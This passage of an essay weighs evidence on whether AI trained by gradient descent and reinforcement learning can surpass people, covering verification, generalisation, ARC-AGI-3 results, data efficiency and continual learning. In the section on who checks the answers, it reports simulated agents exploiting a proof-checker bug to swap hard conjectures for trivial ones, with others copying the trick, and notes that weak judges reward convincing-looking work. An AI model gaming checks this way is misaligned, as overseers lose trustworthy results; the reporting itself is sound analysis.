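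Other experiments have found that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can do. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model from scratch and tried reinforcement learning at different stages. When they applied it directly to the base model, the model solved more school mathematics problems, both in one try and in 32. The range of problems it could solve narrowed only if it had first learned to copy worked solutions. That can't fully explain why Yue and colleagues got a different result, because they also started from base models in mathematics. Thirty-two tries may also be too few for a base model to catch up with one trained by reinforcement learning.

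*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. The researchers invented a puzzle, so they knew exactly what their model had seen before. In pretraining, the model learned to apply one rule at a time to strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. The harder puzzles were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256 tokens allowed, so the model needed shortcuts. It found many, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" without first writing "bc". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 puzzles in 1,024 tries each, but after reinforcement learning it reliably solved such puzzles within 16 tries.

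Training the model to copy its own successful attempts worked less well than reinforcement learning. A successful attempt may contain an invalid step that didn't prevent success, and copying the attempt teaches that step. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in them than in successful ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained an existing language model to simplify logic circuits. The shortcuts were new, but each one condensed steps the model could already perform.

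Experiments have given mixed results on whether a model can learn to combine skills it learned separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill at two-part problems to problems with three to five parts. But the training did not help if the model had never seen a combined problem, even though it could do each part. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem required both, and that reinforcement learning left accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

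Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the results of reinforcement learning depend on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning can make it succeed more often. If it knows all the steps but rarely combines them, it may learn to combine them, as long as some attempts succeed. In Qu's experiments, some small models could carry out every step reliably but learned nothing because they never solved the whole problem. A modest number of worked examples was enough to start the learning. If the model lacks some of the steps, it needs to learn them from other data first.

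This seems the best account of the evidence, and it makes the contrast between new abilities and sharper old ones less important. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will succeed about once in a billion tries, so in practice it can't solve the problem. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the full problem in about 4 per cent of tries, and reinforcement learning can then improve on that. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but the ability to solve the whole problem is new in practice.

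Yue and colleagues note that picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries. In the same sense, AlphaGo Zero's random starting network could already produce every winning game by chance. It became superhuman because each round of training made slightly better moves common, and the next round improved on them.

For premise 4, the more important comparison is between the trained model and people. If a base model could find a proof that no living mathematician could find, but only once in 10,000 tries, training that only made such successes reliable would produce a superhuman mathematician. Most of these experiments also used fairly small models, whereas Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

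### Who checks the answers

A model that learns from its own attempts needs a signal of which ones are good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several signals that a computer can provide, including whether a program passes its tests, whether a proof is valid and how well a plan does in a simulator. These signals vary in reliability. A proof checker examines every step, but tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A simulator may differ from the real world, so a wing designed to exploit an error in the simulated air may not fly.

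Mistakes in checking matter most on the hardest problems. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, 98 per cent of the answers the judge accepts are right. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, the judge accepts about 20 wrong answers for every right one, and training will mostly reinforce wrong answers. A good proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, which helps explain why so many of the most striking results of 2026 were in mathematics.

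Many other kinds of work have no reliable checker. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this as a fundamental limit on reinforcement learning with automatic checking, and *SARL* (2026) calls it a "bottleneck of verifiability". No program can check whether a history book is insightful or whether a peace treaty will last. Waiting to see if the treaty lasts gives one result after many years, and that result depends partly on luck, whereas AlphaGo Zero got millions of results in three days. Human judges can fill some of the gap, since people can often recognise work that is better than their own. But if they can't follow the work, they can only judge how convincing it looks, and training will reward models for being convincing.

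Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the evaluation problem. AI developers need feedback that is fast, detailed and broad enough to measure general intelligence, and that still works when no human solutions are good enough for comparison. Nobody knows how to provide this. A system under strong pressure to improve can also exploit flaws in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

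Two approaches have been suggested for dealing with the shortage of good tests. One is to create tests automatically, for example by having AI systems compete against each other, so that the tests get harder as the systems improve. But it is unclear how to build a practical set of tests that measures general intelligence and not just skill at separate tasks. The other is to use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but these provide feedback only rarely. The shortage would matter much less if models that learned to reason on problems with checkable answers could reason equally well about everything else.

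## Whether what is learned carries over to new kinds of problem

Premise 5 is that what a network learns carries over to new kinds of problem, including problems whose answers no computer can check. Data alone cannot guarantee this, because any set of examples is consistent with more than one rule.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a learner must label strings of three bits and has seen six of the eight possible strings:

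- 000, 001 and 010 have the label 0.
- 101, 110 and 111 have the label 1.

The rules "copy the first bit" and "take the majority" both fit all six examples, but they give opposite answers for the unseen strings, 011 and 100. Copying the first bit gives 0 and 1, while taking the majority gives 1 and 0.

There are four ways to label the two unseen strings, and each corresponds to some rule that fits the examples. If all four are equally likely, any guess about 011 is right in two of the four cases, so no learner can do better than chance. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem generalises this result to all learning algorithms and all possible functions.

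To generalise, a learner needs an inductive bias, meaning that it must favour some functions over others before it sees any data. A suitable bias can work well because real problems are not an even sample of all possible ones. But any argument that neural networks generalise well needs premises about the world as well as about networks.

More data of the same kind may not help a network handle new kinds of problem. If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network can label them all correctly from the ground alone. A million more such photographs would not teach it to distinguish the animals themselves, but a few photographs of cows on beaches might.

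### The case for optimism: a preference for simple rules

Optimists argue that networks have a suitable bias because they favour simple functions and simple functions tend to be right. One reason networks favour simple functions is that these leave more of the weights free, so more settings of the weights compute them. In a network with 100 weights, each either 0 or 1, a function that needs particular values for only ten weights is computed by one setting in 1,024, compared with about one in a trillion for a function that needs particular values for 40.

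In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis repeatedly gave a small network random weights and looked at which function it computed. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow about 3 × 10³⁸ functions. If all of them were equally likely, the same function would practically never come up twice, but simple ones came up again and again.

Gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random, so this is only part of an explanation. A function that is simple for a network may also be the wrong one. For example, a network trained to recognise cows may rely on the colour of the ground, because that is easier to detect than the shape of a cow.

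A more ambitious theory starts from the ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It uses every program that could have produced the data so far, giving each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, as in the Legg–Hutter score. It then predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. Suppose a 1,000-bit program is producing the data. The predictor gives that program an initial weight of at least 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so it gives the whole sequence at least that probability. Each time it gives the correct next symbol a probability below one half, the probability of the whole sequence falls by more than half. This can therefore happen fewer than 1,000 times, however long the sequence is.

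No computer can run this predictor, but training on varied data can approximate it by making that variety part of the network's inductive bias. Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses, with each sequence from a coin with a different random bias. After three heads in four tosses, the prediction with the lowest average loss is a two-thirds chance of heads. A network that reaches the lowest loss has therefore learned to estimate a new coin's bias from its tosses, without any further change to its weights. If it had trained only on fair coins, it would still predict a one-half chance of heads after twenty heads in a row.

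Genewein and colleagues extend this reasoning to language models. A large collection of text contains a great many implicit tasks, and a network that predicts all of them well must have learned something general about working out which task it faces. They do not consider the argument conclusive. They say fundamental shortcomings of current methods may soon become apparent, and mention weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

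The hidden-subset problem shows one gap in the argument. For 50-bit inputs, 50 binary digits are enough to specify the subset, so a short program can produce the labels. Solomonoff's predictor would therefore soon learn them, but gradient descent would not. Another gap is that a trained network approximates the ideal predictor only for the kinds of sequence in its training data, and premise 5 is about other kinds.

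### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether good prediction leads a network to learn the law behind the data. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position very well, even in new solar systems. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

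The researchers then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned the law should need only a few examples. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

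In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, a program searched for a formula that matched the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and all of them were nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. Their top choice was a legal move over 99 per cent of the time, but when researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which the same moves were legal. It had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict moves. This partial knowledge still helped with new tasks. When transformers were trained to judge which player had more pieces, one that had first learned to predict moves was right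 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without telling the models that these ten values were forces. The models predicted the force poorly at most of the other positions, although they must have read Newton's law many times. This was a small test of models from 2025.

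*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated as any two words. The network never learned an accurate map of space, and without one it could not work out distances or forces.

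When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added some noise in training to keep errors from building up, a transformer that could see 100 past positions learned the shape of the orbit. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. When they let it see only the last two positions, the force became almost perfectly readable and the ellipse less so. The reason is that, for a short time step,

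next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that sees 100 positions in an orbit can fit an ellipse and continue along it, so it learned Kepler's description of the orbits. This gave better predictions. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which gravity determines, so it learned something closer to Newton's description. Rothschild's counterexample, that deep networks cannot recover Newton's laws from observations, therefore needs qualifying.

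The reply has limits. Liu and colleagues chose to show two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They also gave every star the same mass. If the masses had varied, as they did in the original experiment, two positions would not have been enough to work out the acceleration. The network also did not output a law, and the researchers found the force inside it because they knew what to look for.

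The original test was also harder than it seems. A light planet's orbit does not depend on its own mass, so the training data contained no information about one of the two masses in the law. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by supplying two force values from each test system, and a version with two bodies of similar mass also failed. But their simulated planets did not pull on each other, so Kepler's ellipses solved the task perfectly. When a shallower law predicts everything in the training data, learning a deeper one does not improve a network's predictions on that data. Training data that included comets, moons and falling objects might have favored the deeper law.

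### Whether records are the wrong thing to learn from

Samadi and Schuppert (2025), in *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks*, make a stronger claim than the orbit experiment supports. They hold that learning algorithms can only interpolate between training examples, and need prior knowledge to go further. They argue that if people supply this knowledge, the machine cannot surpass human expertise, and that if the machine extracts it from the data, no one can be certain that the patterns it found hold elsewhere. Their main example is intensive care, where a patient's combination of failing organs may not match that of any patient in the records.

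Neither networks nor people can be certain that what they have learned will hold for new kinds of problem. Newton could not be certain that his law of gravity held everywhere, and its prediction for Mercury's orbit turned out to be slightly wrong. Scientists extrapolate, test the result and sometimes have to revise their theory. Whether networks only interpolate also depends on what "interpolate" means. In 2021, Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never lie between the training examples in the geometrical sense. Networks that label new photographs correctly are therefore already extrapolating in that sense.

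Judea Pearl objects, more precisely, that records of what happened do not determine what would happen if someone acted differently, unless one adds assumptions about causes. Suppose that in a hospital's records half the patients took a drug, and that 80 per cent of them recovered, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The drug may work, or it may do nothing and doctors may have tended to give it to patients who were going to recover anyway. The records would be the same in both cases, so training a network to predict them perfectly would not reveal which is true. But if the hospital gave the drug to everyone, 80 per cent would recover if the drug works and 60 per cent if it does nothing.

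This is a mathematical fact about passive observation, but language models have other sources of information. Their training text includes reports of experiments and explanations of causes. Pearl accepted in a 2023 interview that this partly solves the problem, because the people who wrote the text already had causal models. In reinforcement learning, models also act and observe the results, which can teach them how software or a game responds, but not whether an untested drug works.

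Learning to act from other people's records causes a related problem, which Genewein and colleagues call self-delusion. Suppose doctors prescribe an antibiotic after seeing a test result that the records leave out. A model that imitates the records might write the prescription by chance, treat it as evidence that the patient tested positive, and continue on that basis. Genewein and colleagues say that newer models do better on this and several related problems, but that it is unclear whether the improvement will continue.

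LeCun objects to relying on text because, he argues, people leave much of what they know about the physical world unwritten. He thinks a machine should learn this by watching and acting, and should predict only a summary of what happens next, because most details, such as the movement of every leaf, are unpredictable and unimportant. In 2025, his group at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is evidence that his approach works, but the group trained V-JEPA 2 by gradient descent too. LeCun's objection is therefore to a particular kind of data and loss, and someone who accepts it can still believe that gradient-based learning will surpass people.

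Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to learning from correct answers. Rothschild quotes his remark that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", which Sutton supported by pointing out that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild replies that the correct answers need not come from a teacher. An animal that predicts what it will see next soon finds out whether it was right, and can correct itself much as a language model does in training. He also recalls that in 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn dismissed neural networks as a form of statistical modelling that would never acquire the systematic rules that thought requires. Statistical modelling has gone much further than they expected.

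### Games without instructions

The best-known tests of machines on unfamiliar problems are the successors to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of puzzle, while ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small computer games. Players receive no instructions and must find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on whether a player succeeds and how few actions they need. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people were able to solve every game.

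The first results on ARC-AGI-3 were 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A few months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a run that cost about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, long enough for about nine games. In a similar run, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average.

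Astra's score depends a lot on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of about $26,000. The higher score came from a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the same pattern in the results of 4 December:

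| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, because the harness stores earlier reasoning but doesn't contain the rules of any game, and the people in the trials could remember their earlier reasoning too. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, instead treats the gap between the scores as a reason to discount the higher one. The lower score is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and it shows how much models depend on good memory.

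The games also provide evidence about Pearl's and LeCun's objections. To play well, a player has to find out what its actions cause and build some model of a small world. Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were and what each control did. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game by writing programs to find routes, handle combat and moving guards, and check its predictions against what it saw. This is close to what critics said language models could not do, although the worlds were small and Astra received them in digital form.

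This ability isn't limited to the largest companies. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that used an openly available model and scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card. Nobody trained its weights on the test games. It learned each game's rules by trying a few actions at a time and keeping files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out.

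The winning score in ARC Prize's annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. This suggests that many of the puzzles need no broad knowledge of the world, so the scores may partly reflect skill at one kind of puzzle.

ARC Prize says Astra's result does not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and rely only on basic concepts that people share. Success at them is good evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar kind of problem, such as an intensive-care patient with a combination of conditions that no one has recorded. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with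 new ideas.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects that present systems cannot come up with fundamentally new ideas. The argument builds on Lerchner (2026), *The Abstraction Fallacy*, which is about consciousness. It has roughly five steps:

1. A physical process is a computation only because someone treats its states as symbols.
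2. Only a being with experiences can divide the world into symbols in this way.
3. Present AI systems learn mainly from symbols that people have already made.
4. Such systems can therefore recombine human concepts but cannot discover basic new ones.
5. Intelligence far beyond ours requires basic new concepts.

If all this is right, a single AI system might stay near the human level in understanding, though it would be faster and remember more. Genewein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and add that large groups of such systems might still surpass people.

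Philosophers have long argued that computation depends on an observer. Bishop (2026) defends a similar view in *From Maps to Metabolism*, finds earlier versions of it in the work of John Searle and others, and still leaves open the possibility of artificial consciousness. A voltage in a chip counts as a 1 because engineers decided that it should, but it has the same effect on the next transistor whatever anyone calls it. So the claims about symbols and experience, like Searle's Chinese room argument, do not limit what a machine can do.

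Present systems mostly learn from symbols made by people, but AlphaGo Zero did not learn from human work. A related program, AlphaZero, learned chess in the same way. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported extracting ideas from AlphaZero that did not appear in human games. They showed examples to four grandmasters, who then became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

This is evidence against the step from human symbols to human concepts, and so is the orbit network of Liu and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues write that current models have no mechanism for discovering the concept of force from scratch, but the orbit network, a transformer that received only positions, came to represent force almost perfectly. In both cases, though, people helped by choosing the board or the coordinates. It is harder to find a useful concept in raw measurements without knowing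 which ones matter.

Whether surpassing humans requires basic new concepts depends on what "surpassing" means. General relativity needed a new idea of space and time, but a proof of an old conjecture may need only a new combination of familiar ideas, and it would still count as surpassing humans on the narrow reading.

Genewein and colleagues support the hypothesis with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They find it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

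They are probably right, but no person living before Newton could have done it either. It took more than two centuries, many generations of scientists and many new instruments. The imaginary model would lack the evidence for relativity as well as the concepts, since nobody had measured the small irregularity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's law fails to explain. A fairer test would end the training data just before a discovery, when the evidence was already available, and see whether the model could make that discovery. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system must check new concepts against physical reality, which they say could limit its progress to the speed of experiments. That would slow a machine down, but it is no reason to expect it to stop at the human level.

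Researchers have begun to train models on historical text, although there is much less of it than the thought experiment assumes. In December 2025, a group at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with training cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. Llama 3.1 was trained on nearly 200 times as many tokens. The group built the Ranke models for studying the past, and the models are too small to be a serious test of whether a model can make scientific discoveries.

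A 2026 model called talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, comes closer to testing premise 5. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1931, before programming languages existed. Given a few example Python programs in its prompt, it could solve some very simple programming problems, though far fewer than a similar model trained on modern text. In one case, it was given a program that encoded messages by shifting letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

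## Whether the system learns fast enough, and goes on learning

The talkie model picked up a little Python from a few examples in its prompt, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Language models therefore learn at very different speeds in training and from a prompt. Premise 6 is that a system learns new things fast enough, or already knows so much that it doesn't need to. Sceptics doubt this because gradient descent needs an enormous number of examples, and because developers normally stop changing a model's weights before anyone starts to use it. These two problems are easy to confuse, but a system could overcome either one and still have the other.

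### How many words it takes

A 13-year-old has heard about 100 million words, according to an estimate cited in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), though *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, which is 250,000 times the child's 100 million. At the same daily rate, the child would need over three million years to hear that many. Even someone who heard and read a billion words in a lifetime would encounter only one word for every 25,000 in the training data.

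The comparison is unfair to the model because it learns many languages and a good deal of chemistry and tax law as well as how to talk. A better test is to train a network on as many words as a child hears. The yearly BabyLM competition does this with limits of 10 million and 100 million words (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that on some tests the best entries have beaten models trained on far more text. But the rules let a network go through the text ten times and use any amount of computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so it may process up to a billion words in all.

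Children still do better than neural networks on some basic points of language. One is binding, the rules that determine whom "him" or "himself" refers to. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that networks did better than chance after 10 million words, as four-year-olds do, but levelled off at about 75 per cent accuracy even with 100 million. Children reach 90 per cent by the age of six, when they have heard perhaps 46 million words.

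With less text, the gap is wider for knowledge than for grammar. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small networks on transcripts of video recorded at home from young children's point of view. One network, trained on the speech from all 20 families, picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67 per cent of the time. On simple questions about how the world works, it was right half the time, which is no better than guessing. The transcripts came to only 2.8 million tokens, or three to four months of listening, so this doesn't show what a network could do with a whole childhood of speech.

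Children also seem to get better at learning. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) found that children learn more words from each additional stretch of speech than from the one before. Language models did not, even when trained on speech addressed to children. If this result holds for larger models, a fixed ratio of 250,000 to one understates the difference, because the child's advantage grows with experience.

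### What the word count leaves out

Children also see, touch and move. Yann LeCun has argued that what they see makes up the difference in data. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as DeepSeek's 32 trillion training tokens.

The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* replies that the raw rate means little, because most of what we see is predictable from what we saw a moment ago. It also says that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and that training networks on pictures as well as text hasn't much changed how quickly they improve with more data. Choosing what to learn could also help children, but the essay gives reason to doubt that they choose well, since many watch the same video hundreds of times.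 These replies seem strong against the argument from bandwidth. They are weaker against the point in *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* that children learn through conversation, where somebody responds to what they have just said. Blind children also get such responses, so the evidence about blind people doesn't count against this point.

Children also inherit something from evolution, but the genome is too small to hold more than a tiny part of what our ancestors experienced. Its six billion bits come to 750 megabytes, about the size of a plain text file of everything a 13-year-old has heard, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. A good learning method, however, needs very little space. The code that trains a language model is far smaller than a megabyte, while the weights it produces can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The genome probably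 supplies a learning method and some useful biases. This supports the sceptics' view that people have something current networks lack, but it also suggests that the missing part is compact enough for engineers to find.

The word count also leaves out what a trained model can learn from its prompt, without any change to its weights. In 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated between Kalamang and English about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. GPT-6 Astra also learned in this way when it succeeded at the ARC-AGI-3 games.

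Chollet would give a system little credit for learning fast if that ability depends on so much pretraining. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that one should compare AIXI with an architecture and its training algorithm, not with a trained model. For premise 6, though, it doesn't matter how the finished system came to learn fast, as long as it does.

A more practical limit is how much a model can take in at once. For DeepSeek's V4 models this is a million tokens, about as many words as a child hears in five weeks. A system can keep notes outside its prompt, as the successful ARC-AGI-3 players did, but much of what a person learns in ten years at a job would be hard to write down.

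### Frozen skills

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the sceptical case using StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league after copying human games and then playing against itself for 60,000 years of game time. Even a human professional who played for two-thirds of every day from birth and reached that level only at 35 would have practised for about 23 years. AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice.

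The essay argues that more training cannot make up for this slowness:

1. Nearly every job involves change, such as a new tool, a new rival or a customer unlike the earlier ones.
2. Coping with a change means learning from the few examples that are available before it matters.
3. A trained model has a large stock of skills, but it acquired each of them slowly and can't adjust them quickly.
4. More data and computing power add to the stock without making the learning much faster.

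The essay argues that even a model that kept updating its weights all day would learn too slowly to keep up. AlphaStar's win rate eventually stopped rising, and some top players suspect this was because each region has only about 200 grandmasters, so the same people met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. A machine might therefore win a five-game match but lose a hundred-game match. For other skills, there is little training data. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist, for example, because the sessions are private.

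Step 4 is the weakest. The essay says that scale improves generalisation very little, if at all, and asks why no language model had produced a correct and new idea in any field. Within a year, models had proved long-open conjectures. There is also direct evidence that larger models learn faster. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that larger networks consistently learn more from each example than smaller ones, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 found that larger models also gained more from the examples in their prompts. Step 3 was true of AlphaStar, which could not read a description of a new strategy and adjust its play, but it is much less true of a model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves.

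The rest of the argument is still serious. The ARC-AGI-3 games take minutes and their rules stay fixed. Nobody has shown that a model can get steadily better at a job over several years, as most people do, while the job changes in ways that nobody writes down for it.

### A world too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton cares more about whether a system keeps learning than about how fast it learns. He and Khurram Javed, a former student with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, make their case in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an October 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore learn only an approximation of the world, which it has to keep revising as its circumstances change. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount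 to about a quarter of intelligence.

Limited capacity makes continued learning valuable. Suppose a device that can store only one number has to predict each day's temperature. The best fixed number is the yearly average, say 10 degrees, which may be wrong by 10 degrees or more in midsummer and midwinter. If the device instead replaces its number every evening with that day's temperature, it will usually be wrong by only two or three degrees. A device that could store an average for each day of the year would gain less from daily updates. According to the hypothesis, every agent is like the one-number device, because the world always contains more patterns than the agent can store.

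*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the big world hypothesis mathematically. It treats the agent as a program running inside its environment, so the environment is always larger than the agent, however large the agent becomes. In the problem it constructs, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But the paper scores agents by "interactivity", which in its experiments is how much continued learning reduces prediction error compared with an agent that has stopped. An agent that stops learning therefore gains nothing by definition, and the result doesn't measure how much a frozen model loses at ordinary work.

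A model with fixed weights can still keep track of change. The forecasting device would do equally well if its program stayed the same and it read yesterday's temperature from a thermometer log. A language model with recent news in its prompt does much the same. Sutton and Javed's argument is strongest where the relevant history is too long for a prompt, or where the model needs a new skill and not just a new fact.

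### How networks forget, and how they stop learning

Developers could in principle leave training switched on. Two separate problems make this difficult.

Catastrophic forgetting means that learning something new erases something learned earlier. It can happen even in a model with two weights and the output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The weights start at zero, and the model trains on an example with inputs 1 and 1 and correct answer 2. Both weights rise to 1. The model then trains on an example with inputs 1 and 0 and correct answer 0. Only the first weight affects this output, so gradient descent lowers it to 0. The model now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would fit both examples, and gradient descent finds them if the examples alternate. It misses them here because the loss on the new example does not measure error on the old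 one.

The usual fix is to keep training on old data along with the new. But according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), developers with a lot of new data most often discard the network and train another from scratch on all the data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

Their own experiments concern the other problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers the old. It develops roughly as follows:

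1. At the start, random weights make the units respond to different features of the input.
2. As one task follows another, more and more units go dormant, giving zero for every input.
3. Other units come to duplicate each other, and many weights grow so large that ordinary steps hardly change what the network does.
4. Each new task therefore begins with less variety to build on than the one before.

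Dohare and colleagues, who include Sutton, paired up the 1,000 categories of ImageNet to make about half a million tasks, such as telling cats from houses. A network learned one task after another, with 1,200 training pictures for each. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline in accuracy had to come from the network. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a network without hidden layers. The decline was similar for many architectures, step sizes and optimisers, and some popular techniques, including Adam, made it worse.

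The collapse can happen even when the task stays the same. The researchers used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm also used on language models, to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The robot improved for about three million time steps and then got worse. After 20 million, it failed in every attempt. Its behaviour had kept changing the data it learned from, and most of the network's units had gone dormant.

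### Continual backpropagation

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose is ordinary gradient descent plus a slow replacement of useless units. For each unit, the program keeps a running average of

size of the unit's output × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.3, while a dormant unit scores 0. Every so often, the program takes the lowest-scoring unit in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network computes. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a while to give it time to become useful. In one experiment, the program replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

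With continual backpropagation, the network kept its ability to learn through thousands of ImageNet tasks, and the robot walking under constant friction went on improving to the end of the experiment. In a third test, a network learned to classify pictures from five new categories at a time, up to 100. Ordinary training left it 5 per cent less accurate than a network trained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed this deficit.

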